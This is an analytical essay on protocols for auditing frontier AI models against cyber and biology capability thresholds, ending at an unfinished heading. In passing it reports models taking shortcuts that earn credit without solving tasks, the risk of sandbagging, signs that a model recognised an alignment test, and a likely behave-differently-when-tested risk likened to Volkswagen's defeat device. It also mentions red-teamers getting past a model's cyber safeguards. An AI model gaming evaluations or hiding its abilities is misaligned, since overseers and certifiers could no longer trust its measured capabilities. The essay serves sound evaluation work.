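Certifying a model against a dangerous-capability threshold normally requires a capability claim, meaning a claim about the best performance the model can reach. If the protocol doesn't specify the type of claim, one auditor may use a standard setup so that models can be compared, while another builds the best harness it can. Both will report a "cyber capability" score, but the first auditor's score will probably be lower.

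OpenAI is one of the companies being evaluated, and some of its advice could help its own products. It suggests Codex CLI, its open-source coding agent, as a possible shared harness for comparing companies' systems, which might favour models that OpenAI developed to work with it. It is less clear whether OpenAI benefits from strong elicitation, because higher scores may impress customers but can also trigger expensive safeguards.

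Government evaluators took a similar position two months later. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to learn what each can do, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about its abilities.

Auditors can rarely test developers' thresholds as written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all twelve companies studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Auditors should restate each threshold in measurable terms and get the developer's written agreement before the first run.

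A shared protocol should also describe the attacker. If the concern is an inexperienced person, AISI recommends prompts that reflect that person's limited knowledge, perhaps by using recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. Prompts written by a professional hacker would test what an expert could do with the system.

### The exact model and its safeguards

A product name does not identify a model precisely enough. Companies that host the same open model may set different limits on how much text it can take in at once (its context length), or run it in a compressed form that needs less computation. NAAIMES warns that these differences can materially change what the model can do, and that a configuration error can do the same without being obvious in the average score. It suggests running a few trial tasks first and investigating any results that differ substantially from published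 ones.

An unreleased model may have no published score to check against, so the auditors depend on the developer to identify the version. The protocol should require every auditor to use the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for the whole test. If the developer replaces it halfway through, the auditors may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work.

The protocol also has to list which safeguards are on. Safeguards should normally be off for testing a capability claim, but testing a claim about safeguard strength requires the ones users will face. If one auditor tests with filters and another without, their scores measure different things even if every other setting matches.

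### The tasks

Auditors who each pick their own "hard cyber tasks" could disagree for that reason alone. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and Intercode, an easier set. The choice between them affected success rates more than the model, prompts, tools, temperature or token limit did. AISI has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge the others.

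Tasks must also be solvable. In the third exercise, a keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another task, an agent could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. Seah and colleagues note that other strategies could still have worked on the affected tasks, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A sensible precaution is to have a human expert complete each task beforehand in the environment the model will use.

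The auditors should keep the tasks private, because the model may have seen public ones in training or may find the answers online. They also need enough different tasks, because ten attempts at one simulated network show little about how the model would perform on others.

### The harness

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed better in simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction as it grows. OpenAI says that testing such a model without compaction would underestimate its capabilities. It also cites CORE-Bench, a general benchmark for AI agents, on which switching the harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed both the measured performance and the cost.

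Smaller changes may not matter. In the third exercise, removing a single tool or adding instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect on the two open models. The tool result makes some sense, because an agent that loses its Python tool can still run Python from the command line.

Keeping the harness fixed helps when comparing results over time. METR uses a small set of common harnesses to estimate the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. When METR moved to new testing software and a larger set of tasks, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up. Otherwise, part of any apparent progress might have come from the software.

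When auditors test a claim about safeguards, the harness should represent the effort an attacker would make. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, then used Codex to build a harness that repeated the method automatically across a long interaction. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a claim about simple attacks. But too large a budget can make an attack seem more likely or more severe than it would be for the attacker in question.

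A practical compromise for testing a capability claim is for each auditor to run two harnesses, a common one and the one it considers strongest, and report both scores. The common harness shows whether the auditors can reproduce each other's work. The auditor's own choice reduces the risk of missing an ability and prevents one flawed design from affecting every result.

### Tokens and attempts

If auditors choose their own token limits, an auditor with a lower limit may find the same model less capable. OpenAI cites an AISI evaluation on simulated networks in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the highest score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

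In the third joint exercise, by contrast, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gained almost nothing, and returns had begun to diminish before 1 million. One model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet more tokens did not help because it kept repeating plans that had already failed. Reaching the limit therefore doesn't show that the limit caused the failure, so auditors need to see how success changes as the limit rises.

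Seah and colleagues used a cheap way to find this out. They recorded the outcome of each run and how many tokens it used, and then calculated what the success rate would have been under smaller limits:

success rate at limit *b* = runs that succeeded with *b* tokens or fewer ÷ all runs

A single set of long runs shows how the result changes with the budget, up to the largest limit tested. If the result levels off near that limit, a larger budget of the same kind would probably not change it. If it is still rising, the auditors should raise the limit or call their result a lower bound.

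A shared protocol needs to specify how many times the model attempts each task and how those attempts are scored. In the third exercise, uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But on about half the Intercode tasks (49% for one model and 57% for the other), the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The result for those tasks depends on whether auditors report the average success rate or whether the model succeeded at least once. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and the chance of at least one success is often more relevant to misuse.

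OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If each attempt costs $200 and 5% of attempts succeed, a success costs $4,000 on average. A criminal gang may easily be able to afford that, even though 5% looks like a poor score.

### Elicitation effort

An auditor who tries less hard to draw out a model's abilities will tend to produce a more reassuring result. A protocol that sets no minimum effort can therefore reward rushed or lenient auditors, particularly if the developer chooses who gets the next contract. The protocol should set a minimum number of staff days and amount of computing, and require testers to log what they tried and why they stopped.

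The effort must not spill over into the tasks that count. NAAIMES recommends splitting them into three separate sets:

- two to five exploratory tasks for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for improving prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, that testers do not look at until they have finished tuning

These percentages are a rule of thumb and work badly for small collections. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the evaluation set would have 8 to 12, and a single task would change the score by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. For certification, it seems better to tune on public tasks and reserve all the private ones for the final test.

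The same settings can elicit more of one model's ability than another's. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's choices are. When Seah and colleagues raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model tried about 142% more distinct tool instructions on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. The other model was much less sensitive, perhaps because it had additional limits on unlikely choices. Seah and colleagues recommend a quick sweep of settings on a few representative tasks to find good ones for each model. Auditors who share a protocol can agree on how to run the sweep and let the resulting temperature differ between models.

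### Scoring and validity checks

A program can check a captured flag, but open-ended answers, such as a plan for a laboratory procedure, require judgement. Evaluators often give this work to another language model with a marking guide. The third exercise's tests on fraud and data leaks used two such graders. One disagreed with human graders in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The automated graders were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, a grader's output described an agent starting a harmful task but still labelled the result an "outright refusal".

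Some of the disagreement in grading came from the instructions. The first version of the grading prompt listed only ways to fail, so the grader sometimes labelled successful outcomes as failures. The French institute noticed that the prompt also asked the grader to work out the type of scenario, which the testers already knew. Human graders differed too, since some forced every case into pass or fail while others more readily chose "not applicable". A shared protocol should therefore include the exact grading prompt, a sample graded by people, and a rule for cases that fit no category. It should also state in advance how to count runs in which the model cheated.

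Auditors then need to check scores for other distortions. OpenAI's list includes shortcuts that earn credit without solving the task, refusals, tasks the model has already seen, broken tasks, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). NAAIMES recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed or unusual runs, and using automated scans only after checking them against human labels.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why a protocol may need to check a model's reasoning as well as its score. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is some evidence against sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. We therefore don't know whether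 the model would have behaved the same way if it had not suspected a test.

### What the report must contain

The report should let another auditor repeat the test and find the cause of any difference in results. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model and any automated grader, along with the model version, host, code version, prompts and settings. Evaluators should label each log as debugging, tuning or final testing. Without labels, an auditor could mistake a debugging run for a result, or pick the most convenient run after seeing them all.

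Preregistration guards against this second problem. The auditors write and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they connect the model. They can still depart from the plan when something breaks, but they record the change and the reason.

Auditors should also agree on how to calculate uncertainty. Otherwise, two auditors with identical data could report different margins of error, and one margin might appear to exclude the threshold while the other did not. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, applied a family of statistical models to data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and in many cases estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

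The public version of the protocol has to leave out some details. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which the Canadian institute favours openness about methods but would withhold sensitive chemical, biological or cyber test material and methods for breaking safeguards. A confidential annex would let the auditors compare this material.

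### What the written standards leave open

The existing documents overlap, but each covers only part of a certification protocol:

- **The network's guidance of July 2026** covers objectives, task selection, elicitation, logging and debugging for automated tests of models. It does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. Tests of agents, safeguard tests and human uplift studies are also outside its scope, although much of its advice applies to agents.
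- **NIST AI 800-2** covers automated benchmark tests of language models and aims to make them more valid, transparent and reproducible. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026. It offers voluntary practices for benchmarks in general and does not set a pass mark for a dangerous capability.
- **STREAM** is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It concerns what a report discloses, so two evaluators could both comply with it after using different harnesses and budgets.
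- **OpenAI's playbook** is the most specific on harnesses and budgets for agents. It leaves the values to the evaluator and does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment.

The government documents draw on shared work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The network built its guidance on the NIST draft. An earlier statement, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, followed a meeting that the American centre, CAISI, hosted in December 2025. CAISI (2026) said that the preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including the NIST draft.

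Agent testing is the largest gap for a cyber certification. After its 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network planned to give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance. Meanwhile, it refers evaluators to documents including the NIST draft and METR's example protocol.

### A one-page example

The protocol below is for an invented model and cyber threshold. With 12 networks, two harnesses and 10 attempts, each auditor makes 240 runs. If a million tokens cost $5, a full run costs $500 and the whole test up to $120,000. Even if every attempt failed, the 95% confidence limit would allow that the model might be able to take over up to 22% of similar networks, assuming the 12 are a fair sample (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Under the result rule, auditors therefore also consider how far the model got and whether its results were still improving as the budget grew.

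| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Capability claim: Model X is below Cyber Level 2, the ability to take full control of a small company's network without human help. The attacker is a competent criminal with public tools and $5,000 of computing per network. |
| Model | Checkpoint 14, on the developer's servers, at full context length and highest reasoning effort. A version trained not to refuse, with filters off. No changes during the test. |
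| Tasks | 12 private simulated networks, each with 20 steps. A human expert has completed every one in the same environment. |
| Harness | A: a common open-source agent with command line, Python, memory and compaction. B: each auditor's own strongest harness. No access to the internet. |
| Budget | 10 attempts per network in each harness, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Success curves from 1 million tokens upwards. |
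| Elicitation | At least two engineers for ten working days, using 3 exploratory and 30 tuning tasks unrelated to the 12 networks. Settings frozen before the first scored run. |
| Scoring | A program checks for a flag on the main server and counts completed steps. Auditors repeat runs with a faulty environment. Confirmed cheating earns no credit and appears separately in the report. |
| Result rule | **Reached:** full control of at least one network in any valid attempt. **Not reached:** no full control, no run beyond step 12, and no gain in steps between 30 million and 100 million tokens. **No finding:** anything else. |
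| Validity checks | Two people read every success and 40 randomly chosen failures. They look for cheating, refusals, tool faults, prior knowledge of the tasks, deliberate underperformance and signs that the model recognised the test. |
| Report | Each auditor submits its form before seeing the other's. It includes all final runs, settings, costs, margins of error, the elicitation log and every departure from the protocol. Network designs go in a confidential annex. |

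## Whether shared protocols or diverse methods are more reliable

A protocol as detailed as the one above should bring auditors' scores closer together, but any mistake in it could lead them all to the same wrong answer. This is a shared error, which several evaluators make because they use the same method, tasks or information. A client who hires several auditors has to decide how much of the work they should do in the same way.

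### The case for a shared protocol

Without a shared protocol, a client can't tell whether two scores differ because the models differ or because the testers do. The institutes' joint exercises showed that software settings can easily create a gap of several points. A fixed procedure removes most of the differences between testers and lets a second team repeat the test and find the first team's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues add that consistent methods make it easier to oversee auditors and compare companies.

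A shared protocol also makes it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. If auditors choose their own tasks and budgets, a developer can hire one whose tests its models usually pass, and outsiders will struggle to show that those tests were too easy. When the protocol fixes the tasks and the minimum effort, the developer gains much less by changing auditors.

A shared protocol probably also improves each auditor's results. A small team that designs a test in a week is likely to leave in a broken tool or an unclear grading prompt, whereas several institutes may already have found and fixed such faults in a shared protocol. The auditors also split the cost of building the protocol.

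### The case for diverse methods

One method can catch a dangerous capability that another misses. Suppose a model has such a capability and each of four auditors has a 30% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, the chance that they all miss it is less than 1% (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). If they all follow the same procedure and any miss comes from a flaw in that procedure, that chance is 30%, however many auditors the client hires.

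Diverse methods are also harder to train against. A developer that knows the tasks, harness and scoring can tune a model to them, perhaps unintentionally, by training it on similar problems. The developer can't prepare in the same way for a test that an auditor hasn't designed yet.

A second kind of check can substantially change an evaluation's result. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI describes, the initial scores implied that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Several auditors could have agreed on the 13-hour estimate if they had all relied on the same scoring program.

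Brundage and colleagues worry that standardisation could lock in immature practices. They want auditors to keep some loosely structured red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to misuse or break a system, because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a protocol.

Auditors with separate protocols can still make the same error. OpenAI gives its evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and it asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. This probably helps outside teams that have only a few days. But if the guidance leaves out a useful technique, every team that relies on the guidance may miss that technique.

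### How correlated errors limit an average

Suppose *n* evaluators each estimate the percentage of tasks that a model can complete, and the client averages their scores. Each evaluator's error has standard deviation *s*, which is roughly its typical size, and variance *s*². The errors of any two evaluators have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average then has this variance:

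*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The formula comes from the variance of the summed errors, which has *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms of *rs*² for the pairs. Averaging the errors divides this variance by *n*².

Consider four evaluators with diverse methods, where *s* is 10 percentage points and *r* is 0.2. The variance is 100 × 1.6 / 4 = 40, so the standard deviation is about 6.3 points. With a shared protocol, each evaluator might be more precise (*s* = 7) but more likely to err in the same direction as the others (*r* = 0.8). The variance is then 49 × 3.4 / 4 = 41.65, and the standard deviation is about 6.5 points. The two arrangements are almost equally accurate. With other numbers of evaluators they are not:

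| Number of evaluators | Error of the average, diverse methods | Error of the average, shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 | 6.3 |

With these invented figures, a shared protocol gives a more accurate average when a client has two auditors, but diverse methods are more accurate when it has ten. Adding nine auditors under the shared protocol reduces the error by less than a point. Which approach is more accurate also depends heavily on *r*. If *r* were 0.3 for diverse methods, the average from four auditors using them would have an error of 6.9 points, and the shared protocol would be slightly better. Nobody appears to have measured *r* for teams of AI auditors.

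Clients can't see these errors directly, only how far apart the scores are, which can be misleading. The typical spread is *s*√(1 − *r*), or 3.1 points for the shared protocol and 8.9 for the diverse methods. The auditors with the shared protocol look almost three times as consistent, although their average is no more accurate. If a client treated the four scores as independent and calculated a standard error from their spread, it would get 1.6 points for the shared protocol and 4.5 for the diverse methods. The true figures are 6.5 and 6.3.

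The formula also leaves out any constant bias. Suppose the shared harness lacks a tool the model needs, which lowers every score by 15 points. All four auditors might report about 40% when the correct score is 55%. Hiring more auditors would not reduce this error, and because everyone agrees, nobody has a reason to look for it. Poor elicitation, refusals and faulty tools all push scores down, so this kind of bias is especially dangerous when auditors are certifying that a model lacks an ability.

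### Whether separate teams make separate mistakes

The argument for diversity assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes. Software engineers based a safety technique called N-version programming on this assumption. Separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and uses the output most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at the same time.

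Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with students at two American universities. The students wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared their output with that of a program they trusted.

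Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two cases.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so working in different places did not prevent them. Knight and Leveson suggest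 that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes on the same parts. AI auditors with different harnesses could all underestimate a model on the same difficult step for a similar reason.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the technique criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described the experiment inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Independence would be hard to establish for AI auditors too, because there are few audits and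 a model's true ability is rarely known.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The study used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

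Combining versions still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. The worst group failed 419 times, hardly better than the 429 failures of a single program at the 95th percentile. Voting removed mistakes unique to one program but left most of the shared ones. Similarly, a second auditor is likely to catch the first one's broken tool but may well miss a misconception they share.

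### Whether AI graders make separate mistakes

Auditors who use language models as graders might each choose one from a different company and treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with graders that had to pick the better of two answers. They also calculated how many independent graders a group was worth, using the same relationship between variance and correlation as above:

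effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Graders | Correlation between errors | Effective number of independent graders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 graders, from 5 open models with 2 prompt styles each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 frontier models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 frontier models, including those 3 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those 6 and 5 open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they tended to be wrong about the same answers. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, so choosing graders from different companies made little difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more correlation between models from the same developer. Like Hossain and colleagues, it also found that more accurate models tend to share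 more of their errors.

Adding weaker open models to the frontier ones doubled the effective number of graders, but, as with the auditors above, less correlation did not always make up for less accuracy. On the dataset used for the table, the majority vote was right 93.3% of the time with the three frontier models and 91.5% with the mixed group. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

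Even using a different kind of grader may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated too. Possible reasons include overly literal reading and similar training, but the data could not distinguish between them.

These experiments concern grading, so their correlations cannot be used directly in the formula for whole audits. But they show that agreement between three AI graders is much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking graders on a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes the graders share. For an audit, people with relevant expertise could grade that set.

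### Virology questions and a laboratory trial

In biology, the choice of method can change an evaluation's conclusion. Frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test also cover skills that could help someone make a virus. Auditors who all used such questions might well agree that a model gives beginners dangerous help.

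Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put beginners in a laboratory instead. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these three core tasks model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence.

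Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested beginners on biology problems at a computer, a method between the question sets and the laboratory. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score.

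| Method | Who does the work | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | The model | Knowledge and advice on short problems | Whether a person can use the advice |
| On-screen tasks | A beginner with the model | Whether the beginner can get useful answers and apply them on a computer | Practical laboratory skill |
| Laboratory trial | A beginner with the model | Whether the beginner completes the physical work | Help to trained biologists, and small effects |

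All three sets of results can be right. A model may be able to give the correct answer, while a beginner doesn't know what to ask or can't spot a wrong reply. In the trial, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to handle cells. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, compares doing well on the benchmarks to memorising a driver's manual, which does not show how well someone drives.

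The trial was also too small to rule out a meaningful effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the internet group's rate or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

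Other measurements point towards a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis designed after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

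AISI's internal studies seem more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that beginners succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with access to a language model. This is compatible with the trial, in which some beginners also succeeded with AI. To measure the model's contribution, researchers need to know how many would have succeeded without it.

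The participants began with mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and gained access to GPT-5 only in August. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst risk from frontier models. By late 2026, the trial is more useful for learning how to test models than for judging what the latest ones can do.

A client who needs a biology certificate could ask every auditor to run the same question set and commission one laboratory trial for them all to use. The trial would show how much a high score on the questions means in practice, though its result would become outdated as models and their users improved. The client would also have to decide which claim matters, because a trial with beginners can't support a finding about a trained biologist, and a question set alone can't show that a beginner would succeed.

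### Crash ratings and diesel emissions

Vehicle testing shows why a common test is useful and why relying on one alone is dangerous. Since 1997 the European programme Euro NCAP has crashed cars under set conditions and published ratings that buyers can compare. Manufacturers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it within months. The programme has since changed its tests several times, so ratings from different periods are not comparable.

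Some designing to the test is welcome in car crash testing. A manufacturer that strengthens a car to survive a standard collision probably makes it safer in similar collisions on the road. This works because the test closely resembles a real collision and the car's strength doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a known pattern of speeds. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the test, then switched on the full emissions controls. It reduced them on the road. The cars would have kept passing no matter how many laboratories repeated the official test.

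In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, and one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both had passed in the laboratory. The road measurements were less repeatable, because traffic, hills and weather varied, but they detected emissions that the laboratory test had missed. From 2017 the European Union required new types of car to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test, with some allowance for the greater uncertainty of road measurements.

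AI auditors face a similar risk, since models sometimes show signs of recognising a test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, but a model might learn to do so without anyone at the company intending it. Repeating a test that the model can recognise would not reveal this. Auditors would need tests that look different to the model, preferably including some that resemble ordinary use.

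### A common core with free investigation

Auditors can combine the two approaches by all running the same small test and using different methods for the rest of their work. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods and widen their enquiries as problems emerge.

The table applies this to the invented Model X from the previous section. It assumes four auditors, each with $120,000 for computing, as before. The budget split is a suggestion, and no certification is known to have used it.

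| Part of the work | What the auditors do | Computing for each auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | All four make 10 attempts at each of 4 private networks with harness A | $20,000 |
| Assigned methods | Each takes a different approach, such as much longer runs, further training on similar tasks, several agents working together, or a human expert working with the model | $60,000 |
| Free investigation | Each follows up anything unusual and tries its own ideas | $40,000 |

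The core checks that all auditors have the same model and a working set-up. The variance formula shows that repeating the same test adds little information after the first few auditors, so the core can be small. Auditors should settle the procedure for the core and the assigned methods before they start.

Auditors who investigate freely can't follow a fixed plan, so they should log what they try and label the results as exploratory. Failing to find an ability this way is even weaker evidence than usual that the model lacks it, because nobody decided beforehand how hard to look.

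The client should choose the assigned methods deliberately. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for likely common failures and change their designs to avoid them, rather than expecting separate designs to avoid them by chance. Each auditor could similarly list the ways its method might miss the capability. If two lists are almost the same, one auditor should switch to another method.

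Auditors should keep the tasks private and change them regularly. In this example, they could keep a pool of 12 networks and replace four after every audit. Leaving some old networks in the core would let them compare new results with earlier ones, and running an older model on the new networks would show whether those are harder. If a new model does much better on the old networks than on new ones of similar difficulty, it may have seen the old ones in training.

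Test material is hard to keep private when the model runs on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on this material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding distinctive data to the tests so that auditors can later check whether a model was trained on them.

Computing would cost $480,000 for the four auditors, the same as if each had spent its full budget on the shared protocol. Staff costs would be higher, because each auditor has to develop a method and the pool needs new tasks. If an expert takes three weeks to build and check one network, replacing four for each audit takes 12 weeks of expert work. Few organisations could do this often. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimate that public bodies might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the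 EU or the United States, though they call their figures rough.

A client who can afford only two auditors should have both use the common core and have each add one method the other doesn't use. A fully shared protocol might make the average of their results slightly more accurate, but when certifying that a model lacks an ability, it matters more that the auditors don't both miss it.

The evidence for the combined design is indirect. The software experiments suggest that separate versions correct individual mistakes but leave many shared ones, and the diesel case shows that a different method can expose what the standard test could never detect. Nobody appears to have compared the arrangements in AI audits. Researchers could do so by training a model to have a known ability that appears only under certain conditions, giving it to teams that use a shared protocol, diverse methods or the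 combined design, and counting how often each group finds the ability.

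## Finding out why two auditors' results differ

When two auditors report different scores for the same model, the difference may be due entirely to chance. Long tests are expensive, so auditors often run them only a few times, and one team can then easily get twice the success rate of another that did exactly the same work. The client should work out how large a gap chance could produce before anyone looks for mistakes.

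### How little ten runs can show

If a model fails a simulated network attack in all ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After *n* attempts without a success, this upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Lowering the bound to 3% takes about 100 attempts, all of them failures.

The uncertainty is just as wide when a model succeeds some of the time. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early checkpoint of the Anthropic model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that a newer checkpoint completed it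 in 6 of 10. The first result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and the second with one from about 26% to 88%.

By Fisher's exact test, if the two checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Here one evaluator tested two versions of a model, but two auditors with ten runs each would have the same difficulty telling a real difference from chance. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range that no model had completed before, which gave AISI other evidence that it was stronger.

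The gap between two auditors has to be very wide before ten runs each can establish it:

| Auditor A | Auditor B | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.09 |
| 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.03 |
| 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.37 |
| 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.07 |
| 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.02 |

Two rates may differ even when the p-value is high, because there may be too few runs to detect the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, each auditor would need 40 to 50 runs. At the $500 a run assumed for the invented Model X, each auditor would spend $20,000 to $25,000 on a single network.

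Auditors can learn more from each run by recording how many steps the model completed. The early Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Averages like these can reveal differences that would not show up in a count of complete successes.

Repeating the same tasks removes only some of the uncertainty in a score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two auditors using different tasks could get quite different scores for such a model, however often they repeated each task. Their margins of error should therefore account for the choice of tasks as well as random variation between runs. AISI does this for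 its narrow cyber tasks by drawing random samples of both tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the result each time.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and the normalised error

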